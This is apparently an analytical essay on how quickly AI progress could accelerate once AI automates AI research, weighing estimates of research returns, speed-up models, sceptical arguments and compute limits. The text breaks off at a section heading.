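The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over all the research, compared with 2020–2024. In a simple economic model with 30 AI researchers for each human, thinking at 30 times the speed, the extra numbers make progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed another 5.5 times, about 15 times in all. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. In a survey of five AI researchers, answers about the total implied a speed-up of 10, while separate answers about each source of improvement implied 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made many of the easy improvements. They assume software has recently doubled every three months, so a speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling to about eleven days.

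The returns to research, r, determine whether progress then accelerates. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, adjust it up and down for several factors, and end at 1.2. Their range implies about a 60% chance that r starts above 1. Their r also accounts for the compute that experiments need.

The returns to parallel labour, p, determine how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. It is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. At 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress only 23% faster. Each doubling of software then takes

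2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before it. With the middle values, each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last. If r is 2.4 it is 11% shorter, and if r is 0.6 it is 15% longer.

The acceleration can last longer if the limits are farther away, because r then falls more slowly. A loop that starts with r at 1.2 stops accelerating after covering only a sixth of the distance to the limits.

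For each run, the simulation draws the four inputs at random from their ranges and calculates the length of each doubling in turn. At least three years' worth of AI progress fits into a single year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years' worth in 18%. That year can begin at any point in the run, not only on the day of full automation.

A single run can count as months or years, depending on how much progress is being measured. With every input at its middle value and compute fixed, software improves at roughly eight times its recent pace, and AI as a whole improves at about four times its recent pace. At that fourfold pace, three years' worth of AI progress takes nine months and ten years' worth takes two and a half years, or longer once software nears its limits.

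The headline figures depend heavily on the range for the initial speed-up, which is partly guesswork. Making three years' worth of progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace, and under that range the chance of an initial speed-up at least that large is 60%. Ten years' worth requires twenty times the recent pace, which has a 17% chance. The simulation's results are almost the same, so the feedback and the limits seem roughly to cancel out over a full year.

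The most extreme fast outcomes, however, do depend on the loop speeding itself up. If the initial pace simply continued, there would be about a 21% chance of three years' worth of progress in four months and no chance of ten years' worth. In the simulation, those chances are 41% and 12%.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. One includes the time it takes to train new models. AI then has to use some of its software gains to shorten training as progress speeds up, but the results hardly change. The other lets AI speed up research gradually over five years before full automation. Because this version starts from less advanced software, Davidson and Houlden also raised r and moved the limits further away, and the chance of ten years' progress in one rises to 32%. Davidson has said that the gradual version gives a slower takeoff if those inputs are left unchanged, as one might expect,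 since the early AI uses up easy improvements.

They ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They do consider it meaningful to say that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. They also put the chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027* at roughly 20%.

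Holding compute fixed makes their takeoff too slow, but other simplifications may make it too fast. The model includes no time for checking that a new system is safe or legal, and it lets labour substitute for scarce experiments to a degree that other researchers dispute. It also counts better data as part of software without accounting for where the data would come from, which Davidson has called one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

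### How far software could improve

The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the four inputs. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two parts, starting with the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 computing operations. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28, making it 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at between two and six factors of ten.

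They then estimate how much better than a human brain a learner could be. People see very little data relative to the number of connections in their brains, so a system with more data might learn 10 to 100,000 times as efficiently. Better-quality data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and a fundamentally better learning method a factor of 3 to 30. With several other gains, the total is 4 to 14 factors of ten. They cut the upper figure from 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

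One critic asked why a better learning method should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. Davidson largely agreed, saying it was fair to argue for a much wider range, and so for more probability on very dramatic explosions. He defended the rest of the exercise, including the evidence that r might already be below 1.

After another reader raised a similar objection, he reran the simulation with room for up to 16 factors of ten beyond the human brain, although that seemed too high to him. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than fifteen years' progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

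A more distant limit matters only if the loop gets far enough for the limit to affect it, so the extra room mostly makes the most extreme outcomes more likely. Gains of this size have some precedent, because the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of about 100 million between 1969 and 2005. That took 36 years, though, and chips started out far less efficient than anything evolution had produced. The simulation could also overestimate progress, because returns to research might collapse well before software reaches its physical limits, for instance if further progress required experiments too large for the available chips.

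### How small differences produce a fast tail

The basic model shows why it is hard to rule out either months or years. Suppose the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, as in the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, and that the takeoff consists of nine doublings, which make software about 500 times as good. The rows differ only in λ − β. The last column adds an initial fivefold speed-up, which divides every duration by five.

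| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Nine doublings | With a fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 75 months | 15 months |
| 0 | the same | 41 months | 8 months |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 25 months | 5 months |
| 0.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 | 50% shorter | 9 months | 1.8 months |

The durations run from over six years to under two months. With the fivefold speed-up, even a loop that is slowing down (the top row) finishes in just over a year. The bottom row should not be taken literally, because its ninth doubling would take about 13 hours even without the speed-up.

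We can't tell from the available evidence which row of the table applies. Chan and colleagues report a 90% range for r of 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield of AI research. If β stays at their average of 1.01, λ − β could be anywhere from about −0.28 to 1.1, which covers every row.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) turn that range into probabilities in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the equation takes a median of 17 months to reach infinity, assuming no initial speed-up, with a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten.

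Those figures leave out the cases in which the loop never runs away. With them included, the same assumptions give a median of a little over two years, with about a 25% chance of less than one year and about a 37% chance of more than five years or never. Uncertainty about r alone produces this combination of a median in years and a substantial chance of months. Li and colleagues chose their distribution to illustrate the mathematics, not as a forecast.

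They also show that the average wait is infinite, even if r is certain to be above 1, because values just above 1 lead to extremely long waits. Forecasters should therefore give probabilities for different lengths of takeoff rather than an average, which could mean very little.

Luck would widen the range even if everyone knew r exactly. Suppose r is 1.39, as in the 17-month calculation, and each doubling comes from a single discovery that arrives at random. The time to reach infinity then averages 19 months, with a 5% chance of less than about 10 months and a 5% chance of more than 32. If progress came from many small discoveries, the luck in their timing would mostly average out.

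### Other forecasts of this kind

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a forecast with a similar shape in December 2025. He gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within one year of the automation of coding, and a 60% chance of arriving within three. The group's model, run with his inputs, gave 26% and 43%. In some runs, superintelligence came only months after the full automation of research. In others, the self-improvement loop stalled until more compute was available.

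Lifland raised the three-year figure so much mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thinks these effects could bring superintelligence within three years even if software alone could not. His 60% therefore reflects these effects as well as the cognitive phase.

The group has since made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model. In August 2026 it added the time needed to train each new system. One of its forecasters also assumes, in a quarter of the runs, that getting from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes at least six months, to allow for delays that nobody has thought to include.

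Other forecasters have given rapid acceleration less weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting skills. This is a fairly low bar, since progress would only have to be three times as fast for two years.

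These figures are not directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's 57%, because only theirs is conditional on AI having already taken over all AI research. When the pilot study asked forecasters to suppose that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, their estimates rose to 18%. Some of their doubt was evidently about whether AI would become that capable in the next few years, rather than how fast progress would be afterwards.

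## The case that the loop does not sustain itself

Some sceptics accept that AI is speeding up AI research and expect it to continue, but doubt that the speed-up can keep itself going. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology. He also says he could well be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

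### What researchers get from more AI

Naam's main data source in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. Naam points out that token use per researcher grew 124-fold at OpenAI, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. At that rate, doubling the tokens adds about 7% to the number of experiments.

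This shows that agent activity is a poor measure of research progress, but the number of experiments isn't a good one either. Agents also write code, fix broken infrastructure and monitor training runs, which could make each experiment more useful without adding to the count. On the other hand, OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so AI may not have caused all of the 1.6-fold rise.

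Naam also argues that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks imply. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, which he converts into a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that an AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. The horizons look long, but OpenAI's researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

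Part of the reason is that hours are a poor measure of difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, yet often fail at complex debugging. The same gain on an index can therefore lengthen the tasks AI can handle by days in one kind of work and by very little in another. OpenAI's figure may also understate the agents' current ability. It covers several months in which they were improving, and a researcher who steps in may only be saving time on a task the agent would have finished anyway.

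Naam also doesn't think running more agents will make up for these weaknesses. Chan and colleagues assume in their 17-month calculation that twice as many AI researchers get 2.6 times as much done. In the experiments Naam reviews, larger teams solve many problems faster but gain much less on harder ones. Each doubling adds a constant amount at best, and often less. He is not persuaded by the 10,000 agents that solved the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, because their number doesn't show what the additional agents contributed.

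If every doubling of software takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, a workforce whose output grows by only a fixed amount each time it doubles must eventually fall behind, though this could happen late. Suppose that the number of agents doubles whenever software does, that each doubling adds as much output as the original team produced, and that each doubling of software takes 20% more research than the one before. The pace then rises to 2.4 times its starting level and doesn't fall below the starting level until software is about 65,000 times as good. If each doubling of the team adds only a tenth of the original output, the pace falls from the start. The experiments so far don't show which of these cases is closer to AI research.

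### How strong the loop is

Naam's measure of the loop's strength comes from the model by Cunningham and colleagues. It shows how much faster software improves once it has become slightly better, with no extra people or chips. The strength is the product of three quantities:

strength = returns to research × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better software

Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. As with r in the basic model, progress accelerates if the product is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

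The first quantity is r, which equals λ/β in the basic model. That model needs only r because it assumes AI does all the research, so doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues need the other two quantities because people still do much of the work, and better AI may add far less research labour than the basic model assumes.

They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year in the period they use. They set the third quantity at 6.5, which means each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

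Nobody has measured the remaining quantity, the research effort gained from more capable AI, but reports from Anthropic's staff allow a rough estimate. In spring 2026 they said AI made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which would make the loop a little more than half as strong as it must be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure for workers' productivity would overstate the gain in research, which depends on experiments as well as labour.

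Another estimate uses research spending. If a company puts each dollar where it buys the most progress, and running AI researchers takes a tenth of its research budget, 10% more AI labour should add about 1% to its research effort. Evidence on the tradeoff between training and running time implies that one more ECI point is worth 15–30% more copies of an AI researcher, so it would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. That is five to ten times too little for the loop to sustain itself, which matches Naam's range. However, the one-tenth share is an assumption, since AI companies do not publish the real figure.

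### Recomputing it

The table shows the loop's strength under other assumptions. The last column uses a higher estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Assumption about research effort | Strength if software efficiency triples each year | Strength if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI takes 10% of research spending | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20–0.41 |
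| Running AI takes 50% of research spending | 0.49–0.98 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Effort grew 1.6-fold over 16 points | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Effort grew 2-fold over 16 points | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Effort grew 4-fold over 16 points | 0.56 | 1.2 |

Naam's conclusion depends most on how much research effort rises as AI gets better. Faster software progress roughly doubles the loop's strength, but raising the share of spending from a tenth to a half makes it five times as strong. With both changes, the loop sustains itself.

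That share is also changing quickly, so any estimate based on it will soon be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it was at most 1% at the start.

A low share also doesn't fit Naam's question, which is whether even fully autonomous AI research would run away. A tenth of spending describes a company where people and experiments still take nearly all the money. Once AI does the researchers' work, the budget would mostly go to running AI and experiments. If those two took equal shares and r were 1, the loop would be between half as strong as it must be to sustain itself and almost strong enough. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so under full automation the loop could fail or succeed by a modest margin. Naam's factor of five to ten is better evidence about the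 loop today than about the loop under full automation.

The estimate from staff reports has a similar weakness, because it averages over 16 points. If AI had doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last four points would each have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

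### Ord's doubts about research itself

Toby Ord's scepticism doesn't depend on these numbers. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says an intelligence explosion is credible but that self-improvement probably won't cause one. He contrasts the old picture of a single program rewriting its own code with the present, in which thousands of people and AI systems work together and AI gradually takes over more of the process.

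Ord argues that AI research is more than programming. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new model designs, and he thinks AI has yet to show that it can do these things. OpenAI's data fit this view, since high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what its agents write. But that could be partly because OpenAI's researchers still choose to set the priorities themselves.

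Research is also more than hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score. Current models may be able to do that, but Ord doubts that they can produce rare ideas like connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units, or the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. Even if an AI had every human research skill, progress might flatten out as the work gets more complex or reaches fundamental limits. In a mathematical paper, Ord also argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent models of it suggest.

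How much this slows AI progress depends on how often such ideas are needed. Patel and Han found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs, which is some evidence that AI can go a long way without such ideas. People could also keep supplying the ideas while AI does the rest. If AI took over 90% of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, so Ord's argument is stronger against a runaway than against a large speed-up.

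Ord has doubts about an explosion, but he worries that even a temporary acceleration could bring five years' progress in a single year, which would leave little chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Someone could share his doubts and still accept Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a better-than-even chance of three years' progress in one.

### A lasting speed-up without a runaway

For acceleration to be self-sustaining, progress must keep getting faster even if a company never adds another chip or researcher. In practice companies keep adding both, and a loop too weak to sustain itself still multiplies the effect. Suppose that extra chips and researchers improve software by 1%, and that the loop has a strength of 0.5. The first 1% leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In the same model, the pace of software progress eventually settles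 at

1 / (1 − strength)

times what it would have been without the loop. At a strength of 0.5 software improves twice as fast, and at two-thirds it improves three times as fast. This faster pace lasts for as long as the other inputs keep growing at their old rate. If they stop growing, it gradually fades.

Naam's estimate implies strengths of 0.1 to 0.2, at which software would improve only 11–25% faster. At 0.56, the value from Anthropic's staff reports, software would improve 2.3 times as fast. Overall AI progress would speed up less, because it also depends on growing compute. If software accounts for half of progress, improving software 2.3 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.65 times as fast.

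Full automation could also bring a large one-off gain, even if the loop then slows down. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years' worth of progress, even though r is only 0.7 and compute does not grow. The new AI workforce speeds up research at once, while the rising difficulty of research slows it more gradually.

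Some speed-ups, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, would be brief because AI may improve only part of the process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress would look dramatic for a while, but further progress would depend on improving the other step.

The pace of progress alone can't show whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development. Productive researchers can make progress fast even when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

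### What the November measurements change

When Naam published his estimate in September 2026, he argued in part that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. In November, METR contradicted this when it found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam's reading was defensible at the time. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. The acceleration became clear once METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

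In any case, a steady trend was weak evidence that the loop is feeble. Naam himself cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to keeping up the current pace. If progress would have slowed without that AI, then AI was already contributing more than the trend line showed.

The finding also suggests that Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, 0.1 to 0.2, may be too low. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up, and a loop that weak could hardly have that effect. Either research effort now rises faster with AI ability than Naam assumed, or Anthropic is getting a temporary boost as it learns to use agents. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Even a doubled pace is compatible with a loop that never runs away.

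METR's result leaves the other parts of Naam's case mostly unaffected. As Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* points out, the result is about well-specified tasks, so it is little evidence about the messier research in which OpenAI's agents needed help. It also doesn't remove diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each further unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. METR did establish that training compute had not started growing faster, so faster compute growth cannot explain the acceleration. But compute was still growing, and nobody has observed how fast AI would improve without that growth.

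## Whether better AI outruns the growing difficulty of research

Forecasters want to predict how AI would improve itself on a fixed number of chips, but they have to rely on data from a period when people did the research and the number of chips kept growing. They use these data to estimate r, the returns to research, which must be above 1 for self-improvement to accelerate.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

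When software and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers usually measure software by the compute it takes to reach a fixed result, such as a certain score on an image-recognition test. If this year's methods need half as much compute as last year's, software has become twice as good. They measure effort by counting researchers, papers or money.

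Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give figures for an estimate based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The training compute that language models need for a given performance fell about threefold a year, which is 1.59 doublings of software quality. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, or 1.23 doublings. If staff are the only input:

r = 1.59 / 1.23 ≈ 1.3

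But OpenAI's researchers also had more chips for their experiments every year. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.88 doublings. Ho and Whitfill combine the two inputs according to their shares of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which puts compute at 59%. Leaving out staff who do no research and adding pay in shares, among other corrections, raises that to about 75%. They settle on 67%:

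r = 1.59 / (0.67 × 1.88 + 0.33 × 1.23) ≈ 0.96

The same company over the same years therefore gives an r above or below 1, depending on whether chips count as research effort.

### The published values

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, is the standard source for the claim that research gets harder. It found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. For the United States economy as a whole, its figures imply an r of about 0.32.

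That number is weakly supported. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalyzed the same data, in which productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, close to the original result. But when they fitted the full model, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They conclude that the case for research effort having driven American productivity must rest on something other than these data.

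Even if ideas get harder to find, r doesn't have to be below 1. Computer hardware is one of Bloom's examples of ideas getting harder to find, but Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's estimates that r for hardware was about 7 over its history, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Those estimates are probably somewhat too high, because they count savings from larger factories and more practised workers as gains from research.

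For software, the best record of progress comes from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have tracked its playing strength since 2013. Erdil and colleagues convert rating points into compute, counting about 100 points as one doubling of software quality. Fitting the model to this series gives an r of about 0.83. The estimate benefits from many measurements over time, but a chess program is very different from a language model.

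Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and colleagues worked, had only an average rate of software progress for computer vision. It compared this rate with growth in the number of people publishing in the field and estimated a value of 1.4. Ho and Whitfill later counted papers instead of authors to make similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9.

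Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is a judgement based on estimates for several fields, including Epoch's central values of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming. They also get about 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by roughly 7% growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. The estimate for algorithms in general deserves little weight, because close to half of the types of algorithm in the comparison barely improved, and a slightly different selection could have put the median near zero.

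The newest estimate of r is 1.07, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It gives more weight to the cost of running AI than to the cost of training it. Tadepalli treats this r as one of two conditions for a software intelligence explosion.

| Source | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
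| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, counting authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning, counting papers | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, by judgement | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

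The ranges for vision, reinforcement learning and language are 90% intervals, and those for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. Only the interval for language is entirely above 1.

The agreement among these values is less impressive than the table suggests, because they share much of their data. Eth and Davidson rely heavily on Epoch's numbers, Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's value of 1.4 for computer vision, and Tadepalli takes the growth of research staff partly from Ho and Whitfill. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's three fields in their 17-month calculation. An error in how Epoch measures research effort would affect most of the literature.

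### Progress that came from more chips

These values may be too high, mainly because compute grew rapidly throughout the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers depended on the extra chips.

In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, compute makes up 67% of research effort and is growing faster than staff, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in total effort. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by only about 26%. Ho and Whitfill say that all their estimates of r should then fall to about a third of their original values. The estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, with the top of its interval barely above 1, and the estimate from OpenAI's figures would drop from 0.96 to 0.32.

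Cutting r to a third may be too severe. It assumes that the company's capacity for experiments stays fixed along with its chips, but better software could let each experiment use less compute. It also uses budget shares to estimate how much each input contributes, which works only if companies buy those inputs in competitive markets and divide their money well. Still, an estimate of r that ignores compute needs some cut, and even a modest one could bring 1.2 or 1.3 below 1.

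More chips also raised measured software progress because some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer, for example, gives small gains at low compute and large gains at high compute. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it to a twentieth for a very large one. As companies move from small models to large ones, measured software progress rises from twofold to twentyfold without any new invention.

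In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimated how much this matters. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that they account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The rest of the gain is a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9% a year. Dividing that 9% by the recent growth rate of staff at AI companies gives an r of about 0.1.

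That is too pessimistic as a forecast. A company that stopped adding chips today would still have an enormous number. If its AI researchers found something as good as the transformer, it would get the large-scale benefit at once and lose only the further gains that used to come as training runs grew. The finding supports any particular value of r less strongly than it supports the idea that past rates of software progress overstate what researchers achieved by themselves.

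### Counting the people who did the work

Errors in measuring research effort can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Authors contribute very different amounts, and their average quality may have changed as the field grew. Ho and Whitfill count papers partly because more productive researchers publish more of them, but papers are also a crude measure of effort.

Deciding whose work to include is harder still. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, but researchers in computer vision did much to develop them. A count of papers on language would miss those researchers, just as a count of OpenAI's staff would miss the academics whose work OpenAI builds on. Bloom's team had the same problem and dropped some cases they had hoped to study. For instance, they had a good record of the falling price of light but could not put together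 a matching record of research, since the savings came from work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

The choice of whose staff growth to use matters because a narrow group in a young field usually grows much faster than the wider field. Tadepalli divides software progress of 0.92 a year, in natural-logarithm units, by staff growth of 0.86 at the leading AI companies, which gives an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that figure instead would give an r of about 4.

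Ho and Whitfill therefore think a broader measure of effort would raise their estimates. They also suggest the increase should be modest, because ideas from outside the big companies may often fail at the scale of the largest models. If so, most of the people in the wider count contributed little, and the narrow count is more accurate.

### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Most estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the compute needed to run each one. Training efficiency and running efficiency often improve together. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months, measured over slightly different periods.

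But some improvements affect training efficiency much more than running efficiency, or the reverse. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from a language model half the size, running it takes half the compute and training it takes a quarter, because a smaller model also needs less data. If all progress were of this kind, training efficiency would grow twice as fast as running efficiency, and r for running would be half the published value. Other methods mainly reduce the compute needed to run a model, such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely.

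Tadepalli's main evidence on running costs comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues. They measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models that anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). Compared with staff growth at AI companies, that gives an r of about 1.4 (interval 0.5 to 2.2).

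The record covers only April 2024 to November 2025 and a small set of models, so Tadepalli gives it half the weight and splits the rest among three estimates of training efficiency. One of these, the 9% a year that does not depend on scale, comes from a single study of older model designs. Without it, the combined r would be 1.26 instead of 1.07, so whether r is barely or comfortably above 1 depends largely on how much to trust that study.

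A company can cut the compute needed to run a model to about a tenth by using perhaps ten to a hundred times as much compute to train it. A company with no new chips could not keep doing this, because it trades one use of chips for another.

### Gains that most estimates leave out

Most estimates of r are also too low because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase, at least in particular areas. Anthropic once estimated informally that these improvements were equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute every year, compared with 2.8-fold from better training algorithms. Counting both would roughly double r.

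That doubling is plausible but generous. Work on later training has expanded quickly, so counting its results also requires counting the growth in effort behind them. Many of these methods are also new, and the easiest discoveries in a new line of research probably come in its first few years.

Eth and Davidson suggest that r could double again once new abilities are counted, since efficiency at a fixed task does not capture them. This step has less evidence behind it. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence itself has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an r based on intelligence would be lower.

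The larger adjustments partly cancel. For language models, dividing the estimate of 1.89 by three to account for fixed chips and doubling it to account for later training gives 1.26. The same steps lower the computer vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.84. Davidson and Houlden also adjusted in both directions and ended at 1.2. Values near 1 therefore look most plausible, but the adjustments are too rough to rule out half or double that, so the true value could be above or below 1.

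### What a given r means for speed

The next table shows how long ten doublings of software, or a thousandfold improvement, would take for values of r across this range. It assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month and that r stays constant. In the middle column, AI researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). In the last column, they duplicate so much work that doubling their number gets only 23% more done (λ = 0.3).

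| r | Ten doublings without duplication | Ten doublings with heavy duplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 8 months | 9 months |
| 1.26 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 1.89 | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 2.7 months | 6 months |

An r slightly above 1 is hard to tell apart from steady exponential growth, in which ten doublings would take ten months. At 1.07 without duplication, software improves only 1.6 times as fast after ten doublings as it did at the start, compared with about 26 times as fast at 1.89. Eth and Davidson calculate that at an r of 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth under 8.

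Heavy duplication makes r matter much less. With it, the fastest case in the table is only about twice as fast as the slowest, rather than almost eight times as fast. Researchers know even less about λ than about r. When effort and output both grow steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but can learn almost nothing about either one separately. In the American productivity data, effort and output rise so closely together that Erdil and colleagues count 67 years of observations as worth about three for separating λ from β. Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of software progress for each field, which helps explain how they arrived at a λ above 1.

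In reality r would also fall as the best improvements ran out. If it falls steadily over 11 years' worth of progress, the middle value in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a loop that starts with an r of 3 keeps accelerating for about seven years' worth. A loop that starts at 1.89 keeps accelerating for about five years' worth, and one that starts at 1.07 begins to slow after less than one. Even then, that last loop would still be running at close to the pace the new AI workforce gave it at the start.

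## Whether computing power and data set the pace

AI could give a company almost unlimited research labour, but researchers test most machine learning ideas by training a model, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company's chips would grow by only about half in four months, while automation could multiply its research labour by a thousand. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10%.

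In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. A company with a fixed number of chips can use them better for a while, but eventually it will be using them about as well as it can. Each improvement then takes more experiments than the last because ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows no matter how many AI researchers are waiting to run experiments.

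### How far thinking can replace experiments

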